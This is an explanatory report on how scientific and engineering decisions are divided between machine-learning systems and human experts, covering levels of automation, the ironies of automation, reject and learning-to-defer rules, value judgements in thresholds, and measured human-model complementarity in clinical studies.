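# Dividing scientific and engineering decisions between machine-learning systems and human experts

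## Background: which decisions are being divided, and how

Scientists and engineers make many of their decisions with the help of machine-learning systems, which are programs that derive their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Such a system may score a telescope image, rank candidate molecules, recommend a furnace setting, or carry out a whole task. Engineering psychologists have long asked how much of a decision to hand over to a machine, and which parts, and much of the vocabulary comes from work on aircraft, air-traffic control and chemical plants.

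An astronomer may have to decide whether to spend an hour on a large telescope observing a faint new point of light. The light may be an exploding star that will soon fade, a passing asteroid, or a flaw in the camera. A spectrum (the light spread out by wavelength) would help identify it, but if it is a camera flaw, the hour would have been better spent on another object. The decision has five steps, and an observatory can automate each to a different degree.

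| Step | Mostly a person's work | Mostly a program's work |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | An astronomer picks the patches of sky to photograph | A scheduling program points the camera all night |
| Analysing | An astronomer compares new and old images by eye | Software subtracts the old image and a classifier scores what remains |
| Choosing | An astronomer ranks the candidates | The program ranks them and fills the observing queue |
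| Acting | An operator points the large telescope | The telescope turns on the program's command |
| Checking afterwards | The team compares the spectrum with its first guess | The program makes the comparison and updates its records |

Programs can now do some of the work in every row of the right-hand column. A simple example is a classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each image. More complex programs, called agents, use large language models to pursue a goal through many steps. They design experiments, write and run the code, and choose what to try next.

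In *decision support*, the system supplies a score, ranking, prediction or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. In *delegation*, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. *Deferral* is a rule for combining the two, as when a system handles some candidates alone and passes the rest to an astronomer. People also use the phrase *human in the loop* wherever someone must approve, correct or be able to stop what the system does, so it covers both an astronomer who studies every image and one who clicks through the queue without looking closely.

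### Lists of strengths and levels of automation

In 1951, a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, planning research on air-traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of memories, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly and smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. Engineers took the Fitts list as a design rule that each function should go to whichever performs it better.

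The psychologists cautioned in 1951 that nobody could foresee what machines people would go on to build, and part of their list is now out of date. It assigned perceiving patterns and generalising from cases to humans, but machine-learning classifiers now do both. An observatory that followed the list to the letter would still have its astronomers sorting images by eye.

Performance is also only one basis for dividing the work. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), a review of the human decisions behind decision-support systems, takes four allocation rules from earlier engineering research. A law may fix the division. If no law does, a designer can compare the quality of human and machine results (the logic of the Fitts list), weigh costs against benefits, or ask what the people involved need and will accept. These rules can conflict. In Meyer's example, a program processes thousands of credit applications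 an hour while a person needs several minutes for each, so a bank that wants a person to see every application must accept much slower service.

The list assigned each function entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank instead proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine completing the task without intervention. At the levels between, the machine suggests options, recommends one, acts once a person approves, or acts unless a person vetoes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A sky survey can therefore rate high on the scale for analysis and low for selecting decisions. The model has no separate class for checking afterwards.

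Which step a designer automates seems to matter. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked through simulations at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automation improved performance most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked normally. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Performance was also worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone.

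Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to turn such findings into guidance for laboratories. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses three modes instead of ten levels: automation, augmentation (the system advises and the person decides) and collaboration (the person and the system work back and forth over a sustained period, each adapting to the other). Routine work and high volume favour automation. Uncertainty, high stakes, unwritten expert knowledge and the need to keep staff in practice favour keeping a person involved. The researchers tried these criteria on genome annotation, the curation of biological collections and protein crystallisation.

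Their review of earlier research concludes that automating information gathering, analysis and action brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the choice, partly because people lose track of the situation when a machine chooses for them. That reason is less certain than the guidance suggests. The thirty-person experiment recorded higher awareness when the machine chose, although one simulated control task cannot settle the question.

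Some researchers reject a single scale. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, point out that it treats a machine's ability to manage a task unaided and its freedom to act without permission as one quantity, though a machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. The paper also cites a US Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Department of Defense to drop the debate over levels because a real mission consists of many functions, often running at once, each with its own division of labour.

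A level can also mislead by hiding how little the person contributes. Meyer asks whether a bank employee who approves a loan on a system's output, with no independent information about the applicant, has made a decision at all. Meyer and a colleague, Douer, have proposed measuring a person's involvement as their share of the uncertainty that the joint process removes. This share falls quickly once the system classifies better than the person, and organisations rarely install a system that classifies worse.

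### How automation changes the work that remains

A deeper objection applies to both lists and levels. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Once a classifier filters the night's images, the astronomer sees a few dozen high-scoring candidates and no longer sees the thousands of dull frames from which she learned what a camera flaw looks like. She has less to do, and her job is now to spot the classifier's mistakes.

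Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, conclude that asking "who does what" cannot succeed, because people adapt their skills and routines to each new machine. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They propose asking instead how to make people and machines get along together. This is persuasive as a criticism of how engineers used the Fitts list, but less so as a replacement for it, since somebody still has to decide whether a program may move the telescope. The 1951 psychologists had already doubted that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead.

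In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge, writing chiefly about industrial process plants, explained why that doubt was justified. She argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and takes on two new ones, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

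Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but after long enough as a monitor, the same operator makes it swing around the target, as a beginner would. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also probably means that something is wrong with the process, so an operator whose skill has faded needs more of it than usual.

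Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the human monitor also has no clear basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

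Her remedies cost money or reduce efficiency. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even where a faster or better method exists. The last irony is that the most successful systems may need the largest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

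Some of these problems are less serious in science. An astronomer can usually reopen a stored image the next morning, so the half-hour limit on attention and an operator's lack of a mental picture of the plant matter less than they do in a control room. Loss of practice and the difficulty of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor apply fully to science. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed published cases and reported that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained, though published cases cannot show how common the problem is.

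### Terms for reliance and its failures

*Over-reliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong. For example, the astronomer books an hour for a candidate with a score of 0.95 although the image plainly shows a satellite streak. *Under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. Bradshaw and colleagues apply the term a little more widely, to any competent machine that people hold back, such as the early Mars rovers. NASA feared the consequences of a failure, so it had a large team of engineers direct the rovers in detail and left much of the rovers' capacity for independent action unused. *Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which an expert can do only with some way to tell the two cases apart.

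Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in an average of 34.2% of the events where they could have. Low use alone does not establish under-reliance, because some of the refusals may have been sound.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Physicians show it when they adopt a diagnostic aid's answer without evaluating the patient's data themselves. An astronomer shows it by opening only the flagged images and missing an exploding star that the classifier scored low. Controlled experiments, described later in this report, have measured the tendency.

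*Deskilling* is the loss of an expert's ability to do a task unaided after a system has taken it over. A pilot who leaves every landing to the automatic equipment may land badly without it. Bainbridge reported a related worry about people who never acquire the skill. The automated plants of 1983 still relied on the experience of former manual operators, and later generations would not have that experience. This report covers measured cases of lost skill with the trials in working practice.

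*Complementarity* means that the person and the system together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose an astronomer classifies 80% of candidates correctly, a classifier 90%, and the astronomer with the classifier's advice 86%. The advice has helped the astronomer, but the observatory would do better to use the classifier by itself. At 93% the pair would be complementary. This can happen when the two make different mistakes, for example when the classifier is reliable on common objects and the astronomer is quick to recognise a defect that the training examples lacked. Meyer calls it a fairly consistent finding that the pair is *not* more accurate than its better member.

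The person's best chance to improve on the model's prediction is often a *broken-leg case*, where the person knows a decisive fact that the model does not take into account. The name comes from a textbook example in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. For the astronomer, the fact might be that a technician bumped the camera that afternoon. Besides accuracy, scientists also want *epistemic control*, meaning the ability to check that a method meets their field's standards and to trace how it reached its result.

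### The human choices inside the system

Every classifier depends on many earlier human judgements, often unrecorded, although comparing "the expert" with "the machine" can suggest that one side is free of them. Somebody chose what to predict, and a classifier that separates real objects from camera flaws will rank candidates differently from one that looks for rare explosions. Analysts also decide which data sources to use, how many years to include, what to discard as an outlier and which categories to merge. Meyer observes that they frequently do this without testing how each choice affects the result.

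These choices can change the answer. Meyer describes a project in which 70 groups analysed the same brain-imaging data, each with a different workflow, and got widely varying results. In another project, 29 groups used the same data set to test whether football referees send off darker-skinned players more often. About two-thirds found a significant effect in the expected direction. An analyst who favours one answer may also keep adjusting the analysis until it produces that answer. Even good choices can stop working over time. Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated influenza cases from search terms, worked quite well at first but later greatly overestimated them.

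The observatory must also choose a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose the scores have good *calibration*, so that about 30% of candidates with a score of 0.3 turn out to be real. Let *p* be the score, *V* the value of confirming a real explosion and *C* the telescope time needed for the observation, with *V* and *C* both measured in hours. Observing is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *C*, so the threshold is *C/V*. For a one-hour observation, the threshold is 0.05 if a team values a confirmed explosion at twenty telescope hours and 0.5 if it values one at two hours. Both teams can use the same classifier, but more training data would not determine their thresholds, because these depend on how much each team values a confirmed explosion.

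Several kinds of evidence bear on how to divide such decisions. Mathematical theory comes first because it shows when passing a case to a person, or combining two judgements, can help at all. Direct comparisons of experts and models follow, then controlled experiments on what people do with machine advice, and trials in working practice. Deployed systems and case reports come next, to show what happens outside a study, followed by interviews, usage records and scientists' arguments for keeping some decisions for themselves. Formal rules come last. Researchers have measured professional judgement more thoroughly in medicine than in most fields, so the report uses medical studies where science and engineering have none as good.

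## Theory: which cases the system should decide and which it should pass on

Suppose a classifier gives a faint new point of light probability *p* of being an exploding star. The observatory can let its software discard the candidate or have an astronomer inspect the image first. Let *L* be the penalty for missing a real explosion and *c* the penalty for one inspection, in the same units. Astronomers also make mistakes, so let *e* be the share of inspected real explosions that the astronomer misses.

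Discarding the candidate has an expected cost of *pL*. Inspecting it costs *c* for certain, plus *peL* to allow for the explosions she misses. Discarding is cheaper only when *pL* < *c* + *peL*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *c* / (*L*(1 − *e*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspection takes one minute of the astronomer's time, that losing a real explosion is as bad as losing 200 minutes, and that she misses 5% of the real ones she inspects. The threshold for passing a candidate to her is then a probability of 1/190, or about 0.53%. Among 10,000 candidates that each have a 0.2% probability of being real, about 20 are real. Discarding them all loses the equivalent of 4,000 minutes, while inspecting them all loses 10,200 (10,000 for the inspections and 200 for the one explosion she misses). At a probability of 1%, about 100 are real, and discarding them all loses 20,000 minutes, compared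 with 11,000 for inspecting them. The threshold is far below 50% because missing an explosion is much worse than spending a minute on an inspection.

| Situation | *c* (minutes) | *L* (minutes) | *e* | Discard below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.53% |
| Attention is scarce, so each minute displaces five minutes' worth of other work | 5 | 200 | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| The loss is irreversible, because the explosion fades and nobody can observe it again | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
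| The telescope will photograph the object again tomorrow | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 5.3% |
| The astronomer misses half of the real ones | 1 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.0% |

In the last row, the less reliable astronomer has fewer candidates to inspect because each look from her achieves less, so fewer candidates are worth a minute of her time. The formula leaves out false alarms. If she mistakes 1% of camera flaws for explosions and each mistake wastes an hour of telescope time (counted as equal to 60 minutes of her time), the threshold in the starting example rises to about 0.84%.

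### The reject option

C. K. Chow worked out an early rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave a weight to each type of error, to correct recognition and to rejection. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), set out the best possible rejection rule and how many cases it leaves unanswered.

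If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *d*, the machine should reject a case whenever its probability of error exceeds *d*. That probability is one minus the probability of the most likely class. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version of this rule. If *d* is 0.2, the machine answers "real" when the probability that a candidate is real is above 0.8, answers "flaw" when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. It treats a candidate at 0.88 the same as one at 0.96, so it doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it puts each case on the correct side of both thresholds. If *d* is above 0.5, the machine never rejects, because the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time.

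Chow also showed that an engineer can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If the probabilities are exact, the cases newly rejected after a slight change in the threshold all have the same chance of error, which equals the threshold. In principle, a laboratory could therefore estimate its error rate without knowing the true answer to any case, but only if it could trust the probabilities.

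### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same cost *d* to every rejected case, whoever receives it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered receivers who are better at some cases than at others. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under a reject option it would pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They called this approach *learning to defer*, and proved that it reduces to the reject option when the receiver's expected loss is the same for every case.

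Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the quantity to minimise as the error rate of the whole system. Let *h*(*x*) be the classifier's answer to case *x*, *m* the expert's answer and *y* the truth. A second function, the rejector *r*(*x*), equals 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if it does not. The loss is the average over all cases of

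**1**[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] · **1**[*r*(*x*) = 0] + **1**[*m* ≠ *y*] · **1**[*r*(*x*) = 1],

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The classifier's mistakes therefore count only on the cases it keeps, and the expert's only on the cases she receives. The best rejector passes on a case when the expert's probability of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. It would send an astronomer a candidate on which the classifier is 90% sure if she would be right 95% of the time, and keep one on which it is 60% sure if she would manage only 55%. A charge for her time can go into the same sum.

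Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers and train it on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the correct class, and it rewards "defer" only on cases the expert got right.

A classifier trained this way can differ from one trained to be right as often as possible. Suppose a night brings 800 bright candidates and 200 faint ones, and the astronomer judges 98% of the bright ones and 60% of the faint ones correctly. Two classifiers are available, and the numbers for them are also invented.

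| | Right on bright | Right on faint | Correct out of 1,000, alone | Correct if the astronomer takes all the bright ones | Correct if she has time for only 100 bright ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, trained for overall accuracy | 95% | 65% | 890 | 914 | 893 |
| Classifier B, trained to be good where she is weak | 70% | 85% | 730 | 954 | 758 |

Classifier B is much worse alone and much better in the team, because its mistakes on bright candidates no longer matter once the astronomer takes them. But the advantage depends on her having time for 800 images. If she can inspect only 100, the observatory should go back to classifier A. (Here each case has a single judge. The next section considers what happens when a person sees the model's answer before deciding.)

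The most accurate classifier can differ from the best one for the team only because real classifiers are limited. Mozannar and Sontag proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two are the same. With a simple model or few examples, fitting the cases the expert finds easy makes the classifier less accurate on the others. They simulated 200 data sets with two groups of cases, an expert who was good at one group, and classifiers that could draw only straight boundaries. Training the classifier together with the rejector, which chooses the cases to pass to the expert, beat training separate models of the classifier and the expert by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the training ignored the classifier's performance on cases the expert got right. When those cases kept full or half weight, the advantage disappeared.

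In a test with image labels from real crowdworkers, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for separate training and about 95.2% for an average annotator alone. These gains are modest, and the images were photographs of subjects such as cats and lorries. Most of the experts in this literature are simulated, and none of Mozannar and Sontag's tests used scientists.

### What the rule needs, and why research often lacks it

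Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the probabilities were completely known, which is seldom true in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Nearly every confidence score a scientist will use is estimated from data, and a later survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), calls the rule inappropriate for such scores.

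Calibration is harder to check at low thresholds. To test whether 0.53% of the candidates scored at 0.53% are real explosions, the astronomer could inspect 1,000 of them, which would take her almost 17 hours. If the score is accurate, she should find about five explosions, but she could easily find two or nine by chance. Scores can also be right on average and wrong for a particular group, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unequal Uncertainty*, their study of credit and reoffending predictions. In a sky survey, the scores for a rare type of explosion might all be too low, but the overall calibration would look fine because the type is rare.

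Learning a deferral rule also requires records of the expert's judgements on cases whose truth later became known, to show where she goes wrong. A spectrum may show within days whether an object is an exploding star, but finding out whether a drug candidate works can take years, and a narrow specialty may have only a few experts to learn from. If an astronomer has missed 2 of 40 confirmed explosions, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Across that range the discard threshold moves only from 0.50% to 0.60%, so the simple cost rule still works with poor data about the expert. Poor data affects learning to defer more, since that method may have to determine whether she is better or worse than a classifier that is right 93% of the time.

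Without such data, a rule that passes on whatever the classifier finds uncertain relies on the assumption that people judge those cases better. Sargeant and colleagues object that this assumption is often unwarranted. Neither a loan officer nor the model can see whether an applicant will default. Likewise, if a smudge covers only three pixels, the astronomer sees the same three pixels as the classifier, so taking another exposure would help more than asking the astronomer.

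The expert's reliability also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's rule for passing on cases uses each case's position in a working session and whether the expert's recent answers were right. On simulated experts modelled on three real image annotators, it raised the whole system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a rule that ignores time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points,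 although feedback mattered more when an expert departed from the pattern.

In research, the hardest requirement is handling new kinds of object. All these rules minimise average loss over cases like those in the training data, which contain no examples of them. A classifier may give a new kind of object a score of 0.1% because it resembles a camera flaw. The software then discards it without anyone looking at it, so the example that would correct the score never enters the training data.

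One remedy is to inspect a random sample of the candidates the software discards. If one discarded candidate in a thousand belongs to a type that the classifier gets wrong, an astronomer who checks 200 a night can expect to find about six in a month. If only one in 100,000 does, she can expect to wait 500 nights for the first. Random checks are therefore better for finding systematic faults in the classifier than for finding very rare objects. An observatory looking for rare objects should give anything unfamiliar a larger *L*, which requires some measure of unfamiliarity besides the classifier's score.

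### When experts are few

The cost rule can require more inspections than anyone has time for. If the astronomer can inspect only 300 candidates a night, she should take the 300 with the highest probabilities, provided that a miss would be equally bad for each. If the last of them has a probability of 4%, inspecting it is worth 0.04 × 190 = 7.6 minutes in the starting example. Any other candidate would have to take its place, so inspecting that candidate must be worth at least 7.6 minutes, even though an inspection still takes only one. The shortage alone raises the threshold from 0.53% to 4%.

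Cases usually arrive one at a time, and each case sent to an expert delays those sent later. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analysed a language model that either answers a question itself or sends it to a queue for expert review. They proved that the best rule is still a threshold, but the threshold changes with the length of the queue. The system should defer when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the extra waiting it causes. Their tests set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and an expert completed a review in 35% of rounds. With these values, their formula implies that the system should never defer where the model is right more than about 69% of the time, even when the queue is empty. If an expert were always free, the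 limit would be 75%.

The system that Saketos and colleagues propose also has to learn how reliable the model is while it runs. It gets feedback on the model's accuracy only from the questions it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. A run of early successes can therefore make the system overestimate the model's accuracy at some level of confidence. It then stops deferring questions at that level and receives no further evidence about them. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in, so the system defers many questions at first and fewer later.

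The study measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. This score was nearly useless on medical examination questions, where the two language models were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the score as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the study's best learning method. On two sets of mathematics questions, the score was informative, and the same rule did about as well as the study's basic algorithm. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right, so it describes a best case for deferral.

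Other recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most deferral rules, including two from 2025 that allow for workload or other resource limits, learn from a fixed set of past cases. Its method learns each person's strengths during operation and keeps their long-run workload within a limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles experts whose accuracy and availability change. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models fatigue as a function of the cases a person has already handled, and sets both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the human. A minimum could help with the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. It would also keep the system's information about the expert current, since Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely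 defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

### The value judgement in a threshold

All these rules take as given how serious an error is. Richard Rudner, a philosopher of science, argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making that judgment themselves. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, and no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

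*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Its main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Classifying borderline growths as harmless could lead to regulation too weak to protect the public, while classifying them as cancer could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because obvious liver damage would still have identified slides from the two higher doses.

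Douglas accepts that some scientific choices do not involve such a judgement. Scientists can ignore the wider consequences when the chance of error is negligible, or when an error would affect nothing outside the field (she suggests research on beams of atoms as an example). She also holds that wanting a result to be true is never evidence for it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should only report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and leave others to weigh the consequences of error. For example, a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child, so declaring it "safe" can't suit both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do. Jeffrey admitted that the proposal faced great difficulties, including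 that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so must still decide that the evidence is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's point one of the strongest against his view. Later philosophers have defended Rudner's conclusion on other grounds. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that scientists who advise governments must, for practical reasons, make value judgements when they communicate their results. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) grant that a recent critic had refuted some versions of the argument, but maintain that research involves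 trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey's proposal suits a classifier better than it suited the physics of 1956, because teams with different thresholds can use the same scores. But those scores still depend on earlier judgements about error. A classifier trained on the 1978 reading of the rat slides would give different probabilities from one trained on the 1990 reading, though each could be perfectly calibrated against its own labels.

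Delegation also removes the later user on whom Jeffrey relied. When software discards a candidate, no vet or doctor receives the number and weighs it. Whoever set the threshold has already done that for every future case. In the starting example, an observatory that discards everything below 0.53% has decided that catching an explosion is worth 200 minutes of an astronomer's time, even if nobody there discussed the figure.

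## Theory: when a person and a model together beat either alone

Deferral rules assign each case to either the person or the model. In most decision support, each case gets an answer from both. An astronomer, for example, sees the classifier's score and then makes up her own mind, and someone has to combine the two answers. Whether combining them beats relying on the better of the two sources alone depends mainly on what happens when the answers differ.

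### Eight patterns of right and wrong

For each yes-or-no case, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person was right before seeing the model's answer, whether the model was right, and whether the final decision was right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each case gets a three-digit code. Code 101 means the astronomer was right, the classifier was wrong, and she kept her answer. Code 010 means she was wrong and rejected the classifier's correct answer. The last two columns below give the counts from two medical studies.

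| Code | Person alone | Model | Final decision | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 | 82 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 10 | 1 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 9 | 238 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 38 | 46 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 5 | 21 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 45 | 202 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 16 | 11 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 161 | 947 |

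Let each code also stand for the share of cases with that pattern. The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the model is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the model's total from the final decision's total cancels 011 and 111, which leaves:

gain over the model = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

The same subtraction for the person gives:

gain over the person = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

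The pair is complementary when both gains are positive. The bracket (101 − 010) applies to disagreements in which the final decision followed the person, and is the number of times she was right minus the number of times she was wrong. The bracket (011 − 100) is the same difference for disagreements in which the final decision followed the model. The bracket (110 − 001) applies to cases where the two agreed but the final decision went against them, and is the number of times they were right minus the number of times they were wrong.

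If nobody ever changes an answer that the person and the model agree on, (110 − 001) is zero and complementarity depends on two conditions. *Human correction* means that when the final decision follows the person's answer over the model's, the person is right more often than not. *Algorithmic correction* means that when it follows the model's answer over the person's, the model is right more often than not. Each condition makes one of the gains positive, so both are necessary and together they are sufficient. If the model is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because final decisions that are more accurate than the model's are then also more accurate than the person's.

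Human correction helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, so an occasional broken-leg case, in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, is not enough. An astronomer who rightly overrules the classifier ten times because someone bumped the camera, but wrongly overrules it fifteen times because she suspects a bump, fails this condition.

The two equations hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions, so they can't predict whether a new pair of person and model will succeed, but they show where a gain or loss came from.

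### Seven clinical data sets

In 288 readings of X-rays for spinal fractures, doctors alone were right 79% of the time, the model alone 78%, and doctors with the model's advice 88%. When the doctors overruled the model, they were right 45 times and wrong 9. When they replaced their own answer with the model's, the new answer was right 38 times and wrong 5. They also changed 26 answers on which they and the model had agreed, making 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of 6. With the model's advice, they therefore got 30 more readings right than the model did alone (45 − 9 − 6) and 27 more than they did alone (38 − 5 − 6).

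Radiologists classifying knee lesions on MRI scans scored 0.76 alone and 0.77 with a model's advice, while the model alone scored 0.80. When the radiologists overruled the model, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. That net loss of 36 accounts for most of the gap between the advised radiologists and the model, which was 46 readings out of 1,548. The advice helped the radiologists slightly, by 15 readings compared with working alone.

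Both groups had the same room for improvement. In each data set, the reader, the model, or both were right in about 95% of cases, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed could have achieved about 95% accuracy.

The published counts do not match the descriptions of the studies. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would produce 84 readings, not 288, and 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would produce 1,440, not 1,548. The accuracies do follow from the counts, but with only 12 X-rays, much of the gain could come from two or three of them.

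Campagner and colleagues found complementarity in three of seven data sets: the X-rays, the ratings of ulcerative colitis and the colorectal lesions. All seven are clinical, and five used a simulated AI system, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | AI system | Person | Model | Together | Disagreements in which the person's answer stood | Person right in those |
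|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 68% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 56% | 83% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 70% | 39% |
| Inflammation, small-bowel videos | simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 73% | 59% |
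| Colorectal lesions | real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 47% | 79% |

The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 video clips with and without a commercial system's advice, and checked the answers against laboratory examination of the tissue. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. The endoscopists did this by weighing their own confidence in each case against how reliable the system seemed. But their unaided and aided answers were at least two weeks apart, so some changes may just reflect a second look. Of the 359 readings they gained over their unaided answers, 72 came from cases where they had agreed with the system.

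### The dominance trap

The model was more accurate than the people in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues use the term *dominance trap* for cases where a strong model prevents complementarity because people no longer catch its errors. They suggest that this happens when people come to rely on the model too much.

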